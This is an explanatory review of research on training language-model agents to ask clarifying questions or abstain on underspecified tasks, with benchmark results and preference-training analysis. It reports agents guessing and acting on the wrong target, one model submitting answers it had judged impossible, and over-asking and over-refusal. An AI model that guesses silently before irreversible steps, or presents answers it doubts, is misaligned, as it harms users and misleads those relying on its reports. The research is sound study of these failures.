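# Training language-model agents to ask clarifying questions and abstain

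## What can an agent do when a request leaves something out?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. The model proposes a step, such as a shell command or a web search, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model stops. People use agents to write code, manage files, book travel and compile research. Their instructions, given in ordinary language, often leave out something the agent needs, and agents tend to guess what is missing. Researchers are trying to train models to ask the user a question, or to stop and say they cannot go on, when guessing would be wrong.

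Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the old reports", and the agent finds two folders the user could mean. One holds the reports from 2023. The other is an archive of reports from several years, which somebody opened last month. A deleted folder may be impossible to recover.

A task is underspecified when the request still allows several different correct outcomes after the agent has looked up everything it can. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes it as a task where the request and its context together do not determine a single sequence of actions. The paper distinguishes this from ambiguity, which is a property of the wording. The phrase "the old reports" is ambiguous, but if the workspace has only one folder of reports, the task is not underspecified and the agent can act.

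In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and identified 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer. In 176 of these, the final wording contained information missing from the first. The scope of the question (a period, a place or a population) was missing in 45% of the 176, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Because the study covers only three people and only conversations that needed a second try, these figures show what kinds of information people leave out, but not how often they do so.

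Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a problem much like the two-folder one in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They wrote 69 tasks for coding agents, based on documented incidents and known tool behaviour. They kept the files and tools the same but made each instruction vaguer in steps, from wording that identified the target exactly to wording such as "the old one", which fitted several candidates. In runs where the agent acted, it touched a wrong target 9.6% of the time under the exact wording and 75.1% under the vaguest. Most of the models were small, so the rates may not carry over to the strongest agents, but it is hard to dispute that vaguer wording led to more errors.

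A confirmation prompt before every command does not solve this. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Such a prompt also asks the user to approve a folder the agent has already chosen instead of asking which folder they meant, and it may never mention the other one.

### Four options

The easiest thing the agent can do is look further. It can open both folders, compare dates, read the team's rule on how long to keep reports, or search the user's earlier messages. If the rule says to delete reports after two years and only one folder is that old, the task was never underspecified. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) sorts cases by whether the missing fact lies with the user or in the environment, and places 89.1% of its cases in the environment and 10.9% with the user. On a mix like that, an agent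 that asked about every doubt would mostly bother people with questions it could have answered itself. But the agent can't learn from the files which reports the user had in mind, even if the dates show when each one was written.

When only the user can supply the missing detail, the agent has to ask a clarifying question, which is one whose answer would change what the agent does. If a user asks it to delete some files and two folders fit the description, it could ask, "Do you mean the 2023 folder or the archive?" Asking "Why do you want them gone?" would help only if the reason showed which folder the user meant. Ji and colleagues argue that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can see the candidates and list them, while an instruction that is vague about the action itself gives it nothing definite to ask about. Asking interrupts the user, and it delays the task if the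 user is away. Agents also may not ask even when they can recognise the gap. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous query when told to judge it, yet mostly answer it directly.

The agent can also choose an interpretation, tell the user which one, and go ahead. This is a stated assumption, as in "I took 'old' to mean the 2023 folder and moved it to the bin. The archive is untouched." *AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates agents that flag their assumptions from those that guess without telling the user. It also has categories for asking and waiting, asking while already at work, and silently leaving out the affected part.

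She et al. would say that flagging an assumption is not enough. They count it as misaligned behaviour when an agent acts on one reading of an underspecified request without checking, even if the reading is plausible, because nothing in the context supports it over the others. That seems right for steps the user can't undo, such as permanent deletion, where the notice reaches the user after the loss. It seems too strict for a draft or a literature search, where a user who disagrees with the stated assumption can send the agent back and lose only a few minutes.

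The remaining option is to abstain, which means declining to answer or act, and saying so, instead of guessing. An agent working overnight with nobody to reply might leave both folders alone and report that it found two and deleted neither. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, gives no credit to an agent that halts silently or to one that expresses doubt while carrying out the critical step.

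When the agent stops also matters. Liu and colleagues describe an agent with instructions to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Frontier models cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed. They honestly told the user that the rebooking had failed, but the traveller was left without a flight. An agent can see some reasons to stop before it does anything, such as a missing detail or two conflicting instructions, but others appear only during the work, when a tool fails or two records disagree. In the reports case, the agent may come across the archive only after it has started on the 2023 folder.

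Caution is useful only when a task calls for it. Liu and colleagues pair each task where the agent should stop with a nearly identical one that it should carry out. They count a pair only if the agent handles both correctly, so an agent that always refuses scores zero, as does one that always acts.

Papers define abstention differently, which affects how to read their numbers. Liu and colleagues count a request for clarification as a form of abstention, whereas Ji and colleagues label asking and refusing separately, and add a label for agents that only analyse, plan or do a dry run. The distinction between asking and abstaining is worth keeping in training because an abstention ends the attempt, whereas after a question the user can reply and the task can still succeed, so a developer can reward what follows.

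### Gaps that the user cannot fill

Suppose the user asks which of the old reports the auditors will want to see in five years. Neither the agent nor the user can know, so no clarifying question would help.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets on when models should hold back, use a simple criterion for this: would more detail make the question answerable? One of their examples is a dog owner who has a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner can supply. By contrast, their category "answer unknown" contains questions that would stay unanswerable however much detail came with them. (They too define abstention broadly, and accept caveats and partial answers as instances of it.)

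Sometimes the answer is known but the model lacks it, for instance when the question is about an event after its training data ends. A search may settle such a question. Without a search tool, the model should say "I don't know", but another model that knows the answer should give it. The two folders, by contrast, are a problem for any agent, however much it knows. A more capable model may read the context better, but neither it nor a weaker model can recover information the context doesn't contain. To train a model to abstain, developers therefore have to find out what that particular model doesn't know, and can then reward an honest "I don't know" above a wrong answer. To train it to ask, they need tasks with missing information and someone to supply it.

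*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, lists human values alongside the query and the model as sources of reasons not to answer. Human values cover the refusal of harmful requests, which is a different subject, since the user who wants old reports deleted is asking for something acceptable.

### Research before agents

Work on clarifying questions predates language-model agents. For *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) gathered 77,097 cases from three technical forums in which someone replied to a post with a question and the poster then supplied the missing information. In their leading example, a user wants help with environment variables on the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is useful, and the user can probably answer it. A question about the make of the wifi card is easy to answer but doesn't help,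 and asking whether the machine runs one exact build of the system will most likely bring a "no" that leaves the helper no better informed. Rao and Daumé ranked questions by their expected value of perfect information, a concept from decision theory: EVPI(q | p) = Σ P(a | p, q) × U(p + a). The sum runs over the possible answers a to a question q about a post p, and each term multiplies the probability P of getting an answer by the usefulness U of the post with that answer added. Experts judged ten candidate questions for each of 500 posts. In 27.7% of cases, the model's top choice was a question that an expert had marked as best, compared with 25.2% for a neural network that used the same information without the formula and 17.5% for a random order. The gain is modest, and when Rao and Daumé removed the question originally asked from the candidates, the neural models were statistically indistinguishable.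 Related work on search engines and question answering produced the test sets Qulac, ClariQ and AmbigQA, which *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) treats as precursors of current research on assistants.

### Where a model picks up the habit

Rao and Daumé's system only ranked questions, but an agent must also decide whether to ask or act. Its tendency to do one or the other comes from the same training that makes it useful. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that this training mainly teaches models to answer questions and gives little guidance on when they need clarification.

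*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual training stages, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably respond to it. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce example responses. The model can learn to ask clarifying questions if some examples show an assistant asking which folder the user means, but if every example shows a finished job, it learns to finish the job instead.

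The next stage is preference training, which uses judgements of which of two responses is better. A person or a model has to decide, for example, whether "Which folder?" is a better response than "Done, I've deleted them." Often a separate reward model is trained to predict these judgements and then scores the main model's output.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts tasks, and a program checks the outcome, such as whether the code passes its tests or the right folder was removed. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and a reward that depends only on the final result is called a completion reward. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and only about ten thousand prompts for the last stage. Developers have since put far more computing power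 into reinforcement learning. Several recipes now train specialist models for different skills and merge them into one, and Lambert stresses that practice still varies widely.

### GRPO, with four rollouts

Many experiments on asking and abstaining use a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Any such method needs to know whether a reward is better or worse than expected. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO samples several rollouts of the same task and uses their average, which saves the memory and the trouble of that second model. Each rollout gets an advantage:

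advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

For example, an agent might produce four rollouts of "delete the old reports" in a training environment where the intended folder is the one from 2023 and a simulated user can reply. In one rollout, the agent asks which folder to delete, gets the answer and deletes the right one. In the other three, it guesses the archive. If the reward is 1 for the right folder and 0 for the wrong one, the mean reward is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. The standard deviation measures the spread of the rewards and is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. Here it is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) ÷ 4) ≈ 0.43.

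| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, then deletes the 2023 folder | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Guesses the archive | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Guesses the archive | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Guesses the archive | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training then makes every token in the first rollout more likely, including the words of the question, and every token in the others less likely. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too much at once.

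Dividing by the spread also enlarges the advantages in groups where nearly all the rollouts did equally well or equally badly. One variant leaves the division out, so the asking rollout above would get +0.75. Lambert notes a drawback of this variant, which is that it removes the extra weight from groups with a single success, and these may be the hard cases from which the model has most to learn.

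A completion reward has the weakness that it credits a lucky guess as much as a clarifying question. If one of the three guesses lands on the 2023 folder by luck, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the question and the lucky guess each get an advantage of +1. Over many groups, asking still earns more on average, because it succeeds every time and a guess between two folders succeeds about half the time. If guesses were right nine times in ten, the average rewards would be nearly equal.

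If all four rollouts guess the archive, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. At least one rollout must ask a question before GRPO can reinforce asking, which is a good reason to give the model some examples of questions through supervised fine-tuning first.

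## How often do agents ask when they should?

An agent's ask rate, the share of tasks on which it asks at least one question, does not show whether it asks on the right tasks. To measure that, researchers need tasks where they know in advance whether a question is necessary. They usually make these by removing information from a complete task.

### Gaps that appear during the work

The data company Scale AI released one such test in April 2026. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) starts from 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could mostly do. Human annotators then added 1,131 blockers, three to five per task. A blocker is a missing, ambiguous or contradictory item that the agent must resolve to do the task correctly. For example, one database task is to count "quick pit stops", but neither the database nor its documentation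 defines "quick". The annotators had to reject any blocker that an experienced developer could guess, such as a standard port number. Each task also had to be one that reference models passed at most 5% of the time without help.

Most of the blockers can't be spotted from the request alone. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases, its questions covered 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases.

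The agent can use a tool, ask_human, to put questions to a simulated colleague. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them, or "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. According to the test's public page, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agent's instructions mention the colleague and tell the agent to ask when it can't resolve something from the environment.

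Trinh and colleagues score the questions in two ways. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of the blockers that the agent's questions resolve. Ask-F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five blockers, and four of the questions each resolve a different blocker, its recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 80% and its precision is 4 ÷ 50 = 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would score 80%. One that asked a single good question and guessed the rest would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%. That is more than twice the score of the agent that asked 50 questions, although it resolved only a quarter as many blockers.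 Whether that ranking is right depends on how much harm a wrong guess does, which Ask-F1 doesn't measure.

The pass rates below are the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts. (The paper's running text gives slightly different figures for some of them.)

| Tasks | Model | Pass rate, full information | Pass rate, with ask_human | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
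| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
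| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The fall in pass rates exaggerates how poorly the models asked questions, because a single unresolved blocker fails the whole task. If Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in 0.61⁴ ≈ 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, and its actual pass rate on the database tasks was 39%. Recall, which ranges from 14% to 61%, is therefore a better measure of how often these models asked when they should have.

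The GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, and more than half of those questions addressed a blocker, but they did not ask about most blockers. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, and only about a third addressed a blocker. Opus 4.6 asked more than four questions per task on both database and software tasks. On the software tasks, only 26% of its questions were useful, or about 1.2 per task, against an average of 3.55 blockers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have seen so much ordinary engineering practice that they can always find a reasonable default in software, while an undefined business term in a database is easier to recognize as missing information. That seems plausible, though they did not test it directly.

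Some of the low precision comes from the simulated colleague's rules. The colleague rejects a broad question even when it touches on a blocker, and it answers at most one blocker per question, so an agent that bundles two good questions into one gets half of what a real colleague would tell it. But the rules cannot explain a recall of 14%. Precision and recall both improved when Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on Ask-F1.

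### Tasks that need no question

Every HiL-Bench task contains blockers, so an agent that asked something on every task would never be wrong to ask. Measuring over-asking requires some tasks that the agent can finish unaided. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides these for three kinds of long task: software repair, work with many online tools, and office work in a simulated company. A language model identifies the pieces of information in an instruction and deletes one or two, and agents then attempt the shortened version several times. Pu and colleagues call the version outcome-critical if the agents always fail, benign if they always succeed, because they could infer what was missing, and divergent if results vary.

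They also discard versions in which the deletion leaves a different but complete task. For example, "Find me all users" is a clear request, even if the original specified users aged 18 to 34.

The final set has 285 versions. The table gives the ask rates of five models from late 2025, with a simulated user available to answer.

| Model | Online tools | Office work | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
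| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

These rates set a minimum for both kinds of error. In the online-tools set, 20 of the 100 versions are benign, meaning that agents can manage without asking. GPT-5.2 stayed silent in only 3% of its runs, so even if all of those were on benign versions, it asked in at least 85% of benign runs. In software repair, 31 of the 100 versions are outcome-critical. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs, so it must have guessed in at least 20 of every 31 outcome-critical runs, or about two thirds. The same model can seem careful in office tasks and reckless in software repair, so a single ask rate per model is of little use to a developer.

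GPT-5.2's many questions helped raise its pass rate on software repair from 69% to 91% when the user was available, while Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 79%. But they also burdened the user more. A language model reviewed the runs that contained questions and found unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's, compared with 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The most common fault across the models was asking compound questions, which HiL-Bench penalizes.

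How much an agent asks also depends on what it is told about the user. Pu and colleagues added a note to Sonnet 4.5's instructions on the online-tools set. When the note described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, the model asked 124 questions in 300 runs. When it described a supervisor waiting in a live session to answer, the model asked 266. Being able to ask the user raised the average share of each task that the model completed by 16.7 percentage points with the executive and 25.6 with the supervisor. The model asked the supervisor more than twice as many questions for about nine additional points, and some users may not find that gain worth the interruptions.

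The paired tasks in AgentAbstain are a stricter test of the same balance. Liu and colleagues ran 17 models, released up to spring 2026, on 263 pairs. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both halves correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. The average across all models was 45.7%. An agent that ignored the task and decided at random could reach 25% at most.

On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those where they should have stopped or asked. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, at 91.7% and 43.6%. Only Opus 4.7 scored higher on holding back than on acting. Two of the eight categories cover underspecified tasks. The highest paired score was 69.4% where a required detail was missing and 53.3% where the requested action was ambiguous. Liu and colleagues accept either a refusal or a clarifying question, so some of these successes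 are refusals where a question would have served the user better.

About half of the tasks require the agent to change something, such as by sending an email, and the rest require only a report. The models refused or asked in 63% of responses in the first group and 62% in the second, so they were not noticeably more careful when a task involved making a change. This is troubling for anyone who lets an agent delete files.

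### Overlooking a gap and ignoring one

An agent that guesses may have failed to detect that information was missing, or it may have detected this and continued anyway. The difference matters to developers because a model that already detects missing information only needs to be trained to ask or abstain when it does.

For research questions, the main problem seems to be that agents overlook missing details. Wen and colleagues used their records of what three researchers left out to choose which details to cut from the queries in three existing benchmarks. They gave the edited queries to three agents that search the literature and write long reports, and GPT-5.4 mini sorted the responses into three groups. In "Ask", the agent asks the user a question instead of answering; in "Assume", it answers on a stated assumption; and in "Unaware", it answers as if nothing were missing. GPT-5.4 mini's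 labels agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 192 responses.

Even with every removable detail gone, GPT-5.4 asked in only 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two smaller models trained for this kind of work, asked in at most 2%. Between 48% and 93% of responses were Unaware. Scores for meeting the user's original need fell by 26% to 65%, but Wen and colleagues found no significant change in how often the cited documents supported the claims. Checking the citations would therefore not show a user that an answer addressed the wrong question.

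Some of the Unaware responses may be defensible. One original query is about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy, and the shortened version asks about the drug's advantages and risks in general. The shortened question makes sense on its own, and many experts would just answer it. Pu and colleagues filter out such cases, whereas Wen and colleagues checked that the shortened queries were natural and coherent, a check that a complete new question would also pass. The agents also weren't told to look for missing details, unlike those in HiL-Bench. The Unaware shares therefore probably overstate how often the agents erred, though the drop in scores shows that the missing details often mattered.

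In three of the four conditions, responses that stated an assumption lost more quality than Unaware responses. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents mention a gap mainly when it is severe. If so, stating the assumption may not have caused the loss.

In HiL-Bench, each family of models failed in a different way. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 records of failed runs. The GPT models mostly formed a wrong belief early and confidently acted on it for the rest of the run. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column named "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though, according to the documentation, the column did not exist in the live database. Giving these models a tool for asking questions made little difference because they rarely identified anything to ask about.

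Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was stuck. It explored at length, sometimes wrote that the task was impossible, and submitted an answer anyway. The paper reports this in 45% of one class of failures when the model had no way to ask, and in 40% when it had a tool for asking. Each figure is based on 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to stall on database tasks when it could not ask. When it could ask, it went ahead more often, but often used the wrong table or column. These descriptions are based on small groups of runs classified by one model, so they are better treated as hypotheses about each model family than as settled traits.

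Liu and colleagues found a similar disregard for evidence in tasks where the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started work. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, a tool had already returned the decisive information before the agent went wrong. The agents may not have understood that information, but Su and Cardie found that models can often identify an ambiguous query when told to judge it, which suggests that at least some did.

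### Scores from late 2026

The models in these studies are now several generations old. On 27 May 2026, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best HiL-Bench pass rate with ask_human was around 30%. On 5 December 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.0%. Scale Labs had only one model above 67% in October and five by December.

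The December ranking does not label its scores, but they match pass rates over 300 tasks rather than Ask-F1. They are not directly comparable with the April table, because Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% in the ranking and 24% in the paper when both kinds of task are combined. Within the ranking, though, GPT-5.4 scores 9.7%, more than 55 points below GPT-6 Astra. Since no model can pass without resolving the blockers, newer models must be finding far more of them.

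The ranking doesn't show how many questions the agents ask, and one that asked 50 per task could have an excellent pass rate. The paper's latest Ask-F1 scores are for models from spring 2026. GPT-5.5 leads with 53%; its questions covered 53% of the blockers, and 53% of them were on target. There are also no December scores for agents given full information. The April models passed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had every answer, and newer ones would presumably do better, so even the leaders probably still score lower when they have to ask. Developers can also train on the 200 tasks that Scale has made public. The December figures show that agents under-ask much less on this kind of task than they did in spring, but not whether they over-ask more.

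### Questions in everyday use

Field data give a more favourable impression, even of the older models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) draws on 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Secondary reports often compare the agent's questions with the user's interruptions instead. This comparison also comes from Anthropic. According to the company's summary, as CFA UK reposted it, Claude Code stops to ask on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Both comparisons can be true, but only the earlier one is about how the agent responds to harder work.

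Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons why the agent stopped, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

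Only the 13% are clearly questions about an underspecified request. Some of the choices between approaches would also count, because the user had a definite preference that the agent couldn't look up. For the others, any competent choice would do.

Claude stops to ask more often on more complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it has some awareness of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it acts, may affect how often it stops. The data cover one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software, between late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions to check Claude's classifications.

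These findings are consistent with the benchmarks, because Anthropic counted the questions agents asked, while the benchmarks count the gaps they missed. Suppose that 10 of 100 simple tasks and 30 of 100 complex ones contain a gap, and that an agent asks about 40% of the gaps in each group. It will ask 4 questions on the simple tasks and 12 on the complex ones, three times as many, but still guess at 60% of the gaps in both groups. Nobody can calculate that percentage for the real sessions, because nobody has labelled which of them contained a gap.

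The sessions also favour asking more than the tests do. Claude Code's users were there to reply, and in Pu and colleagues' experiment, adding a note about a waiting supervisor led to many more questions. Everyday requests also contain many omissions that a sensible default can fill, whereas HiL-Bench excludes these by design, so its low recall does not mean that the same share of ordinary jobs goes wrong.

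Agents can ask many questions and still miss the information they need. Opus 4.6 asked more questions per software task than there were blockers, but resolved only about a third of the blockers. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) found that, on planning problems, agents were only slightly more likely to uncover facts that would change the best plan than facts that would not. Anthropic's data hint at the same problem. When people interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of those interruptions must have provided information that the agent could have asked for.

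## Why do models trained on human preferences tend to guess?

Models may guess partly because of the examples and judgements that developers use after pretraining. The instruction data used for supervised fine-tuning mostly pairs a request with a finished answer. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) searched UltraChat, a large open collection of such data, and found that the assistant asked a question of any kind in only about 12% of samples.

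Preference labels may make this worse. A rater usually reads the conversation so far and ranks several candidates for the assistant's next reply. Suppose a user wants a cover letter but doesn't name the job. One candidate is a polished, generic letter and the other asks which job it is for. The rater can judge the letter as it stands, but the value of the question depends on the user's answer and the letter that would follow, and the rater sees neither. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that raters in this position may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much over a question that looks incomplete, which could explain why chatbots rarely ask.

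UltraFeedback, an open preference dataset, fits their account. Shaikh and colleagues found questions in 13.8% of its preferred responses and 18.4% of its rejected ones. But a language model rated the responses, and the count includes every kind of question, so the figures are only weak evidence about how people rate clarifying questions.

### Grounding gaps

Linguists use "grounding" to mean what speakers do to make sure they understand each other. Shaikh and colleagues counted three grounding acts. A clarification request checks the meaning of something already said. For example, a student claims to be "like the president" of the class, and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question asks for more information ("Are you happy about the new position?"), and an acknowledgement only signals understanding ("I see"). Either kind of question can be a clarifying question.

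"Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations" compared how often GPT-3.5 and people use grounding acts, such as follow-up questions and clarification requests, to establish shared understanding. It used 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, given the same conversation history, and GPT-4 labelled the grounding acts in both versions. On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. In the emotional-support conversations, the human supporters asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages and made clarification requests in 3.1%, while GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 10.8% and made no clarification requests. In the lessons, GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-up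 questions as the teachers, but made clarification requests in only 0.6% of its messages, compared with 3.8% of theirs.

These rates don't show whether the questions came at the right moments, so Shaikh and colleagues also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. On the scale they use, kappa is 0 when two speakers' choices coincide no more often than expected by chance and 100 when they coincide perfectly.

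To find out which stage of training was responsible, they trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, with supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat and then with direct preference optimization (DPO) on UltraFeedback. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Agreement with people showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning, but it fell for all three acts as DPO went on. They also tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human feedback with either DPO or PPO. The table gives the results for emotional support.

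| Speaker | Follow-up questions | Clarification requests | Agreement with people on clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 3.1% | 48 |
| Llama 7B, pretrained | 15.6% | 3.0% | 14 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% | 2.2% | 14 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 11.2% | 2.1% | 5 |
| After fine-tuning and PPO | 12.1% | 2.6% | 7 |

(The 48 is the agreement between pairs of human counsellors, and it rests on only four clarification requests.)

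The paper concludes that preference training reduces grounding acts. This holds for follow-up questions, which fell by a fifth with PPO and a quarter with DPO. Clarification requests barely changed with DPO and became slightly more common with PPO, after a larger drop during supervised fine-tuning. In Mistral, they went from 0.5% of messages to 0.9% after DPO, a difference well within the margin of error. The experiment is decent evidence that preference training makes models ask fewer follow-up questions and choose less well when to ask, but it does not show that this stage removes clarification requests.

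### Counting the next turn

Zhang and colleagues propose judging a reply by the outcome it leads to. If the reply is a question, the user answers it and sees the model's next response before judging whether the request has been met. The researchers call the resulting labels double-turn preferences.

Their leading example is "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4 replied with Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, while Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback. Suppose half the people who ask this mean soccer and half mean American football, and a rater gives one point to a reply that contains the answer they wanted. "Cristiano Ronaldo" satisfies half of the raters, so it averages 0.5. "Do you mean soccer or American football?" contains no answer, so it scores 0, and the label favours the guess. If the conversation runs for one more turn before it is rated,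 the soccer fans say "soccer" and get Ronaldo, and the others say "American football" and get Burrow. The clarifying question then averages 1 while the guess still averages 0.5, so the label favours the clarifying question.

More generally, let *p* be the share of users who mean the more common reading, *a* the chance that the model answers correctly once it knows the reading, and *c* the penalty for interrupting the user, measured in correct answers. Guessing the more common reading has an expected value of *pa*, and asking has an expected value of *a* − *c*, so asking is better when *c* < (1 − *p*)*a*. With two equally common readings and *a* = 0.9, asking is better when *c* is below 0.45. If 95% of users mean the same thing, that limit falls to 0.045, and a sensible assistant would often just answer.

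Zhang and colleagues' labels use a simpler rule. They score a clarifying question by the share of simulated users who end up with the right answer, and the only penalty for asking is that a direct answer wins ties. Each recorded answer counts as one user, even if few people would want it. For example, AmbigQA, the source of their test questions, lists both "29 August 1949" and "7:00 a.m." as answers to when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, though few people who ask that want the hour.

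The experiments used three base models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, and short factual queries that people had typed into Google. The models first learned from clarifying questions written by GPT-4. Then, for about 65,000 further queries, each model put its candidate clarifying questions to a simulated user that had been given a target answer, and the outcomes determined the preference labels for DPO. The test set had 1,960 queries, 1,172 of them ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 acceptable answers each. In the table, F1 combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the users' answers that the model found.

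| Model's behaviour | Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | Supervised only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks | Supervised only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks | Plus single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks | Plus double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers | Supervised only | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Asks or answers | Plus double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

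The single-turn labels came from Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million judgements of single replies. Double-turn labels beat them by four to six points on every base model, which is good evidence that a judge who sees only one turn is poor at telling useful questions from useless ones. But Starling only ranked questions against other questions. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on single-turn labels to choose between asking and answering, so their experiment can't show whether such labels push models towards answering.

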